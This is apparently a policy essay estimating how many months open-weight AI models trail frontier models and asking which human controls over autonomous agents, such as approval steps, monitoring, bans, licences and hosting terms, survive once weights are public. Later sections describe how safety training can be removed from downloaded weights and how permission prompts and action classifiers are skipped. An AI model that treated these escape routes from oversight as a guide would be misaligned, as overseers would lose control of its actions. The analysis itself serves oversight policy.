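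That explanation doesn't work for AA-Briefcase, a private set of business tasks in which an agent has to sort through large collections of files and produce spreadsheets and similar documents. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 1,543 points, second only to Claude Fable 5, which was just five weeks older and scored 1,574. If the scores follow the usual Elo formula from chess, a 31-point difference means that Fable 5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons. Kimi K3 worked for nearly an hour per task on questions it could not have seen, which makes this result the strongest evidence for a short gap.

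The lag was even longer on a very different test. Epoch AI had models answer questions about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

| Test | Kind of work | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 tasks | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, 70 tasks | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 5 months |
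| AISI, simulated network | One 20-hour task | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | One 20-hour task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | Mixed hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, PortBench | Rebuilding a program | GLM-5.2 | More than 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis, AA-Briefcase | Office work with many files | Kimi K3 | Just short of a model 5 weeks older |
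| Artificial Analysis, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | None |

A fair guess is that the lag for long unattended work is about six months, a month longer than for general capability, though anything from three to nine months is plausible. For well-specified jobs whose results can be checked automatically, the lag may already be close to zero.

### Time horizons of open-weight models

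A time horizon would be a more direct measure, because it measures how long a task a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

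METR has measured few open-weight models. The last one in its update log, which runs to May 2026, is Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. A commenter in the online discussion *how far behind are open models* gives the model's 50% time horizon as 58 minutes, on a par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. That is a lag of about eight months, while Epoch's average lag for general capability at the time was three months.

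No comparable figure exists for GLM-5.2 or the Kimi K3 series, and METR has had trouble measuring the leaders' models as well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its early 2026 suite would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer evaluations, and its full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

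### From months to task length

In the absence of direct measurements, a short calculation gives a follower's horizon from its lag. Suppose that the leader's horizon doubles every D months. Starting from H₀, it is

H₀ · 2^(t/D)

after t months. A follower that is L months behind has the horizon that the leader had L months ago, which is H₀ · 2^((t − L)/D). Dividing the second by the first gives the follower's horizon as a fraction of the leader's:

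2^(−L/D)

METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a follower four months behind has 50% of the leader's time horizon, one six months behind has 35%, and one eight months behind has 25%.

The follower can do a job of any length T exactly L months after the leader can, however fast the horizons grow. The leader can do the job once its horizon reaches T, which happens after D · log₂(T/H₀) months. Solving the same equation for the follower gives D · log₂(T/H₀) + L.

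The table shows this for a leader that starts at 16 hours (a round number for illustration), with D = 4 and L = 8.

| Months from now | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 | 32 hours | 8 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours | 16 hours |
| 12 | 128 hours | 32 hours |

The follower's horizon is a quarter of the leader's in every row, and the difference grows from 12 hours to 96. The follower still reaches the leader's present level in month eight.

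Real models don't follow the formula exactly, because horizons jump with each release. An eight-month lag should have left Kimi K2 Thinking with about a quarter of the leading horizon when it came out. It actually had 42% of the leading horizon, which was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, set by GPT-5 three months earlier.

The ratio is also hard to interpret as a difference in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes, and that difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.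 A follower with half the leader's horizon may be nearly as capable or clearly weaker, depending on how long the two horizons are.

### Why a fixed threshold matters more than the relative gap

Suppose the wholesaler wants an agent to maintain the code of its online shop, and a typical job would take a skilled programmer eight hours. In the table, the leader's agent became able to do eight-hour jobs four months ago, and the follower's will be able to do them four months from now. By then the leader's agent will be able to do 32-hour jobs, but the wholesaler has none. Both agents will be able to do the work it does have, so the leader's greater ability will no longer be enough to keep the customer.

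The commenter who cited Kimi's time horizon makes a similar argument about "absolute breakpoints", levels at which an open-weight model becomes useful however far ahead the best models are. Some buyers also evidently want to stay involved in the work. The commenter pays for Opus 4.6 but still sometimes uses a small open-weight Qwen model, partly because its weaknesses force close supervision, which helps the user keep understanding the code.

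The threshold argument fails where a better agent always wins. A trading firm or a security team competes against other people's agents, so the level it needs rises with the best model on the market. The relative gap matters to such buyers, and the leaders could keep them as customers well after a follower had passed any particular level. For ordering stock, answering customers and maintaining a web shop, a good enough agent seems mostly sufficient, although a much better one might find cheaper suppliers.

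Faster progress by the leaders would widen the gap only for jobs their models cannot yet do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If this cut the leader's doubling time from four months to two, while followers started six months behind and kept doubling every four, the leader would reach 16 times its present horizon in 8 months and the followers in 22. The lag for jobs that need that horizon would grow to 14 months, but followers would be able to do the jobs the leader can already do on the same date as before.

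Progress may also be slower on real work than on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real research tasks that its models complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If D for messy work is 12 months instead of four, a follower six months behind has 71% of the leader's horizon. The relative gap is then smaller, but the leader reaches each threshold later, so the period for setting norms also starts later.

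### How reliable must an agent be before the reviewer goes?

An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours fails about half of all eight-hour jobs, and no sensible buyer would remove the reviewer at that point. The relevant threshold for an autonomy norm therefore includes both a task length and a success rate. The success rate a buyer needs depends on how much harm an unnoticed mistake would do.

Kimi K2 Thinking had a time horizon of 58 minutes at a 50% success rate, but about 15 minutes or less at 80%. That is a factor of about four, or two doublings. If horizons double every four months, agents' success rate on a given task would take about eight months to rise from 50% to 80%, which is longer than most estimates of the lag. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so requiring 80% should delay the leader and the follower about equally. The window would start later, but the lag would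 stay about the same.

Even an 80% success rate is low for work that nobody checks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. Extending the curve through Kimi's two figures gives a 99% horizon of under a minute. That estimate is too rough to take literally, especially as Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with length among short tasks. It does suggest that years of progress separate the 50% success rate people usually quote from the rate at which a careful buyer would stop checking, at least on tasks as varied as METR's. A purchasing agent that does the same few things every day could reach that rate much sooner.

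Even the leading models are far from able to do some kinds of work unsupervised. METR's new evaluations include tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design tests for other AI models, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

Followers could try to make up for lower reliability by running an agent more than once. The forum user louismegatron argues that Chinese open-weight models can match leading Western ones on METR's tasks if given two attempts instead of one, and still cost less. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so two attempts with a 50% chance each give a 75% chance of at least one success. Repetition can be cheap, since a full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro.

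The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but METR's data suggest they mostly aren't. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50% with one attempt and 58% with two, and can't exceed 67% with any number of attempts.

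A person or program also has to identify which attempt worked. A program can do this for code with thorough tests, and a cheap follower model could then replace a leader's agent without human involvement. But if two runs of the wholesaler's purchasing agent choose different suppliers, an employee has to do the review that the wholesaler hoped to avoid and compare the orders.

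## Why do followers catch up so quickly?

If progress depended on computing power alone, followers would be much more than five months behind. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Followers manage with less because each level of capability becomes cheaper to reach once someone has reached it. Part of the saving comes from general technical progress, and the rest comes more directly from the leaders, through their methods, former staff and model outputs.

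### The falling cost of a fixed capability

In 2017, training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace such falls to two causes: chips perform more calculations per dollar, and better training methods need fewer calculations. They write a model's performance p as

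p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on computing, f_h converts it into a number of calculations, and f_a converts those into performance. Both functions improve over time. Calculations per dollar doubled about every two years, while the calculations needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved about every nine months. Together, these rates make a fixed level of performance about 3.6 times cheaper each year.

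For language models, researchers disagree widely about the second rate, which is how much the training compute (the total calculations used to make a model) needed for a fixed capability falls each year. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues estimated a yearly fall of about threefold from 2012 to 2023. That estimate mainly covers pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a yearly fall of several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

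The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The paper combines Epoch's figures for training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. For each score, it draws a line through the models that had reached that score with the least compute so far, and takes the slope as the rate of progress. The median slope was 16-fold a year, and an average using the paper's own weights was about 60-fold. The paper's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, which is wide enough to include the older estimate.

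The estimates conflict partly because they count different things. MIRI's analysis includes the later stages of training, which brought unusually large gains as recent models learned to reason through problems at length. One commenter on the full post found a 16- to 26-fold fall reasonable for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but too high for real catch-up progress. MIRI's method also makes a follower that trains on a leader's outputs look very efficient, because it omits the compute used to build the leader's model. MIRI's rate therefore probably already includes much of the benefit of distillation from leaders' models. Three- to tenfold a year seems a safer range for gains from better methods and data alone.

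### From a compute gap to a delay in months

Suppose that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, and that the leader used an amount C to reach it first. After t years, the same capability takes C/6^t. A follower with a third of the leader's original compute can afford it when

C/6^t = C/3, so t = log(3)/log(6) ≈ 0.61 years,

or about seven months. For a leader with g times the follower's compute and a yearly fall of r, the delay is log(g)/log(r) years. The table gives it in months.

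| Leader's compute relative to follower's | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 20 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 times | 25 | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| 16 times | 30 | 19 | 11 | 8 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so a tenfold disadvantage causes only about twice the delay of a threefold one. But at a rate of sixfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be 15 months behind, and the best open-weight models are much closer than that.

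One reason is that the example holds the follower's compute fixed. Pilz and colleagues note that the compute used to train the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010, which is a fourfold increase each year. If the follower's compute grows at that rate while the compute needed to reach the old target falls sixfold a year, the follower's compute grows 24-fold a year relative to what the target requires. The delay then drops to about four months for a follower that starts with a third of the leader's compute, and to about nine months for one that starts with a tenth.

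The example also leaves out some things that slow followers. It assumes that they learn of every improvement immediately and can use it at their own scale. Some improvements give their full benefit only in very large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates the gain from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. Better data may account for most of the progress attributed to better algorithms, and a follower can't get a dataset by reading a paper about it. If a follower learns of a new method only when the leader's model comes out, and its own training run takes three months, it will be at least three months behind.

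### Why the leaders stay ahead anyway

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of efficiency gains that explain why followers benefit so much but don't simply overtake the leaders. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance over time, which also helps the developers with the most money.

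If training costs fall sixfold a year, a follower with a $100 million budget can, after one year, train a model that would originally have cost $600 million. About three months later, it can match the model a leader originally trained for $1 billion. But after the first year, the leader could already spend $1 billion to train a model that would originally have cost $6 billion, so the follower has matched only the leader's earlier model.

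The access effect gives the wholesaler a second supplier, but the leaders are still first to offer agents for harder jobs because of the performance effect. The leaders' advantage fades on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Models that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves them. Ordering stock may also have a ceiling, though a much higher one.

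Only one follower has to train a comparable model for others to catch up too. Pilz and colleagues point out that once that follower releases the model's weights, others can skip the investment in training.

### Published methods and moving staff

A follower can skip failed experiments if it knows what worked. Sometimes it only needs to know that something is possible. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, although little about its design was public. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute.

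People also carry knowledge between companies, but the evidence on this is thin. Researchers move in both directions between OpenAI and smaller developers such as Mistral AI. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, which gives the leaders an advantage in hiring. But The Next Web (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. This probably strengthens followers abroad, though researchers who never worked in the US don't bring them any US developer's unpublished methods.

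No one seems to have a credible estimate of how many months followers gain by copying. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold compute gap, because the leaders copy too. They read DeepSeek's papers on efficiency, and a technique that both sides use doesn't change the ratio between them. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that efficiency is more central to research at Chinese laboratories, largely out of necessity, but US companies work on it as well. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could learn everything by copying.

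### How distillation works

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from. The original technique trains a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now use the term more loosely, to mean training on a stronger model's answers, usually collected through its paid service.

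Training a model on a stronger model's outputs takes much less computing power than developing the same skills the way the leaders do. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model a problem, lets it try repeatedly and strengthens whatever worked. Every attempt uses computing power, and many fail. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that US firms now use more than half of their computing resources for work related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can start by training on the successful attempts. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model.

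Agents are relatively easy to distil. A provider can hide its model's reasoning, but ChinaTalk notes that a coding agent's actions remain visible because most of its tools, such as those that edit files and run tests, work on the customer's machine. A follower can then run the tests itself and keep only the sequences of actions that led to working code.

The student model also has to be large enough. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into models of different sizes, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, close to R1's 79.8%. The version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Even with distillation, followers probably still need their own reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task.

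Much distillation is legitimate. Leading developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and anyone can distil an open-weight model whose licence allows it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" for extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction.

### Anthropic's allegations of February 2026

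On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, or training their own models on its outputs. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the three firms used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, aimed at coding agents and tool use. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, covering agents that reason, write code and operate a computer. DeepSeek had only about 150,000. In some of them, it asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and it could use such grades as the reward signal in its own reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic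 to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns "with high confidence" using internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data that outsiders cannot check. It also has a commercial interest and uses the findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Its statement includes no reply from the accused firms. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that several leading Chinese laboratories dispute the broader claim that distillation is behind their progress.

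The allegations have since grown. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* attributes more than 151 million of them to Alibaba. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the FBI and two other US agencies also accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from US models. These reports make it more likely that the practice is widespread, but the number of messages is a poor guide to how much any developer gained. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges alleged in February, yet two months later it released one of the strongest open-weight models, though it may have had other sources that Anthropic couldn't see.

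### How many months is distillation worth?

The most specific estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. According to ChinaTalk, IFP started from a 16-fold compute advantage of the top US laboratories over Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. IFP then used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 to estimate that distillation recovers about half of that lead, or 6.5 months.

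80,000 Hours equates the same benefit to having four times as many chips. This follows from the logarithm in the formula above, because quadrupling a follower's compute reduces a 16-fold gap to a fourfold one, and log(4) is half of log(16). A 13-month delay at a 16-fold gap corresponds to r ≈ 13, which is plausible if r covers both cheaper training and growing budgets.

But the estimate rests on little evidence. DeepSeek was distilling its own model and had access to all of its reasoning. An outsider who sees only some of a model's output would probably gain less. IFP's later policy report says that countering distillation could add about seven months to the US lead, but it attributes this to "a US industry estimate", so the figure may not be independent of the companies that complain about distillation.

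Other estimates are similar or lower. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted by the Hindustan Times, thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times". At r = 13, a twofold compute saving equals about three months, and a fourfold saving about six and a half.

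*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is not the main driver of Chinese progress, and that progress would therefore not stop or slow sharply without it, though it accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new model a very good start in reasoning. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict anything.

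The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a method that saves six months once can halve a developer's lag even if the developer does most of its own research. Without the method, it would fall six months further behind and then progress at about the same speed. A benefit of three to six months would fit most of the evidence and the sceptics' view that followers do most of the work themselves.

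Distillation also does little to help a follower overtake the leader. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned the company's AI division from distilling other firms' models. According to one Chinese account, he argued that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance surpass it.

### Second-hand training material and access to chips

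Developers buy much of what they use for reinforcement learning. An environment for training agents might be a simulated company with email, a database and a few hundred tasks, plus a program that checks whether the agent completed each one. ChinaTalk says that leading laboratories pay a premium for the newest environments and datasets, and that sellers often offer them more widely and at far lower prices some months later. A follower that waits can buy the same training material for less and spend the savings elsewhere. No one has measured how many months this saves followers, but the effect could be substantial if Epoch AI is right that better data drives most software progress.

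Followers in China also have more chips than export controls might suggest. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power, but only a tenfold advantage in access to it. Chinese developers narrow the gap by buying chips that the US has approved for sale, smuggling others, ordering from foreign factories through intermediaries and renting computing power abroad. IFP reports that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

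With r = 13 again, narrowing a 50-fold gap to a tenfold one saves a follower about seven and a half months. That makes access to chips at least as important as distillation. But the formula may exaggerate the effect of such large gaps. It implies that widening the gap from tenfold to 100-fold would add 11 months to the US lead, while IFP expects an advantage well over 100-fold to add only "several months".

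Followers such as Meta and Google can buy the chips they want, so their compute gap is small and, as the formula predicts, their lag is shorter. Most of the remaining lag may be the time it takes to train and test a model.

### What could make the lag grow?

The lag could lengthen without anyone intending it, most simply if the leaders' budgets grow faster than the followers'. US companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and weaker domestic chips hold Chinese developers back. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the compute gap in the near term, but tentatively guesses that the overall gap has not changed much so far. At r = 13, each doubling of the compute gap adds about three months to the lag, so the leaders would need about four doublings to gain a year.

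AI models that speed up their own developer's research could have a larger effect. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Despite this increase, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

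The two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast, well short of double. The real gain could be smaller, because people must check the results and experiments have to wait for chips. METR's higher estimate for Anthropic's models covers only well-defined tasks.

Outside evidence on whether progress has sped up is mixed. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking had shown no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

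If a leader progressed 1.35 times as fast while followers kept their old pace, it would gain about four months on them every year, so a five-month lag would become nine months after one year. But followers can also use agents for research, including the leaders' public agents and any open-weight model. The leaders' only exclusive advantages are their unreleased models and the compute to run many more copies at once. The lag should therefore grow by less than four months a year at this level of automation. It could grow much faster if a developer automated most of its research with models that nobody else could use.

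## Which human controls survive when weights are public?

If the wholesaler moves its purchasing agent from a Claude model to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, it can still have an employee approve payments by keeping the approval step in its scaffold. But Anthropic can no longer require that step, and Moonshot mostly can't either. The outsiders who still can are lawmakers, insurers and, less obviously, the company whose servers run the model.

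### Approval steps and trained habits

An entrant can write its own scaffold, so it isn't bound by any leading developer's defaults. Changing the scaffold seems to have little effect on performance. In Moonshot's model card, Kimi K3 scores 67.5 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, with Moonshot's own scaffold (Kimi Code) and 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, it scores slightly higher in Anthropic's Claude Code (73.7) than in Kimi Code (72.9). Moonshot also advertises that the model can sustain long engineering sessions "with minimal human oversight", so an entrant that left out approval steps would be using it as intended.

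Scaffolds still matter in other ways. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because they think Anthropic has built better products around its model. An entrant can remove an approval step in an afternoon, but would probably take much longer to match the rest of Claude Code.

Anyone who holds the weights can also change a trained habit, often easily, as AISI notes about models trained to refuse harmful requests. Many buyers wouldn't want to, though. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code and had Claude classify why it had stopped. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval before acting in only 11%. A purchasing agent would be worse if it never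 asked which of two product codes the wholesaler meant, so buyers would presumably keep those questions. They have more reason to remove the requests for approval, which an autonomy norm depends on.

### Monitoring, bans and withdrawal

AISI points out that developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor every copy, ban users or withdraw the model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading its weights from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and running them on rented cloud servers. It sent no queries to Z.ai, the model's developer, so Z.ai could not monitor the tests or stop them by closing an account.

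Some buyers want this independence for reasons unrelated to avoiding oversight. AISI notes, among other benefits of open weights, that providers can't change or retire a model customers rely on, and that customers don't have to send data back to the provider. A wholesaler that has built its purchasing routines around one model would value that independence even if it was happy to have a person approve every payment.

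Rules on deployers still apply in full after a model's weights are public. If a law required a person to approve every payment above a certain amount, an inspector could ask a wholesaler for last month's approvals, whether the orders were proposed by Claude or by an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. With the open-weight model, the regulator would lose one source of evidence, because no developer would hold a record of the agent's requests. Small firms that run a model on their own machines might also escape notice. But regulators can find and fine a company much more easily than they can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The main weakness of such rules is how long they take to introduce.

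### Kimi K3 needs a data-centre server

Public weights are little use without a machine that can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. The model uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token, because only 16 of its 896 groups of parameters, called experts, are active. The chipmaker AMD (2026) explains that this reduces computation but not memory, because different tokens can use different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded.

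AMD ran Kimi K3 on eight of its MI355X data-centre chips, each with 288 GiB of memory. It calculates that the weights take up about 191 GiB per chip, and that a single text of a million tokens would need another 14 GiB per chip. Holding the weights alone takes almost 50 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte laptop. AMD meant this setup only to show that the model loads and answers correctly, and makes no claims about speed. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many users, according to Northflank, which sells cloud services for running such models.

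Analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run Kimi K3 on their own infrastructure because of the cost. Firms can rent servers instead of buying them, as CAISI did, but they would still need engineers to set up and maintain the model. Most wholesalers would probably pay a hosting company that runs the model for many customers.

### Hosting companies can bring back terms and monitoring

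On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers already offered the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most of them charged the same as Moonshot. According to Scientific American, open weights make other companies' servers part of the model's distribution system. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI handled through its developer service at the end of March.

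A host has most of the powers that Moonshot gave up, at least over its own customers. It can set terms, monitor requests, close accounts and stop offering the model. Databricks forbids customers of its Kimi service from using the models to build competing ones, and NVIDIA (2026) offers a trial of Kimi K3 under its own terms of service. A host could use the same kind of contract to require human approval of payments, though checking whether a person had approved them would be as hard for it as for Anthropic or OpenAI.

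Competition between hosts is a bigger obstacle. A customer who dislikes one host's approval clause can get the same model from another at about the same price. An agreement among hosts would therefore need almost all of them to join, and there are more hosts than leading developers.

The model's developer could in principle solve this through its licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires any company that sells access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. The blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. Moonshot could therefore bind most large hosts by adding an approval clause to every such agreement, but so far it seems to want a share of their revenue instead.

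Governments could also use these contracts. Peter Harrell, a former US official cited by Interconnected, thinks courts might treat merely downloading weights as a transfer of information, which the government may have no power to prohibit. A US host that has signed an agreement with Moonshot is clearly doing business with it, so existing controls on transactions would more plainly apply. However, companies that run Kimi K3 only internally need no agreement, so neither Moonshot nor a regulator could use these contracts to control them.

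### Meta's licence and the permissive alternative

Meta's Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October 2026, has a similar restriction. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue must notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before selling access to the model. Smaller developers can run it, adapt it and build products on it without an upfront fee. These conditions protect Meta's income but do not directly affect how closely anyone supervises an agent.

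Suppose Meta added a licence condition requiring a person to approve payments. A large host would probably comply, because Meta could sue it. The wholesaler could ignore the condition with little risk, since Meta can't see what happens on the wholesaler's machines. It could also choose a DeepSeek model. Financial Express contrasts Muse Spark Open with DeepSeek's models, whose permissive licences let companies host and resell them with no revenue limit. A norm in a licence therefore lasts only until a comparable model is released under a permissive licence.

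Meta keeps stronger controls over its best model by not releasing the weights. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that the more advanced Muse Wonder remains closed, and that Meta's Alexandr Wang generally cited security and performance as reasons for keeping the company's best technology closed.

### Consumer hardware takes about a year

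Hosting companies lose their influence over a task once a model small enough to run in an office can do it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. In late November 2026, its overview of research on open-weight models listed no update to that finding.

Meta's recent releases show that small firms can now run agents on their own machines. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Kimi K3, and can run on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Muse Glimmer, from August, has 30 billion parameters and would take up about 17 gigabytes at Kimi K3's 4.5 bits per parameter. Meta designed the Glimmer family to run on a laptop, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta launches new open-weight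 AI models*. It built Glimmer especially for agents that run locally and released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, 2026). These releases don't show how far such models are behind the frontier, so Epoch's estimate, though old, is still the best available.

If open-weight models in general are five months behind the leading developers and those that fit on consumer hardware are 12 months behind, then for about seven months buyers can avoid the leading developers but still need data-centre hardware. Hosts have the most influence during that period. It could be shorter, because Epoch's figure for consumer hardware is "a year or less", or longer for long unattended jobs, on which followers tend to do worse. Firms that can rent and manage their own servers can avoid the hosts' influence entirely.

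The table shows who controls each form of norm in the three cases.

| Control | Leading developer's closed model | Open-weight model from a host | Open-weight model on the firm's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step in the scaffold | Whoever writes the scaffold | Whoever writes the scaffold | Whoever writes the scaffold |
| Trained habit | Developer | Developer, unless the host changes it | The firm |
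| Terms of use, monitoring and bans | Developer or its partner | Host | In practice, nobody |
| Withdrawal | Developer | Host, for its own customers | Nobody |
| Rule on deployers | Lawmakers or regulators | Lawmakers or regulators | Lawmakers or regulators |

### Leading developers already sell agents that don't ask

An entrant would not be the first to offer an agent that works without step-by-step approval. Claude Code used to ask before each action by default. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20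 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

Users can also skip permission prompts entirely, using bypass mode in Claude Code or Full Access in OpenAI's Codex. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. When prompts do appear, users approve 97% of them.

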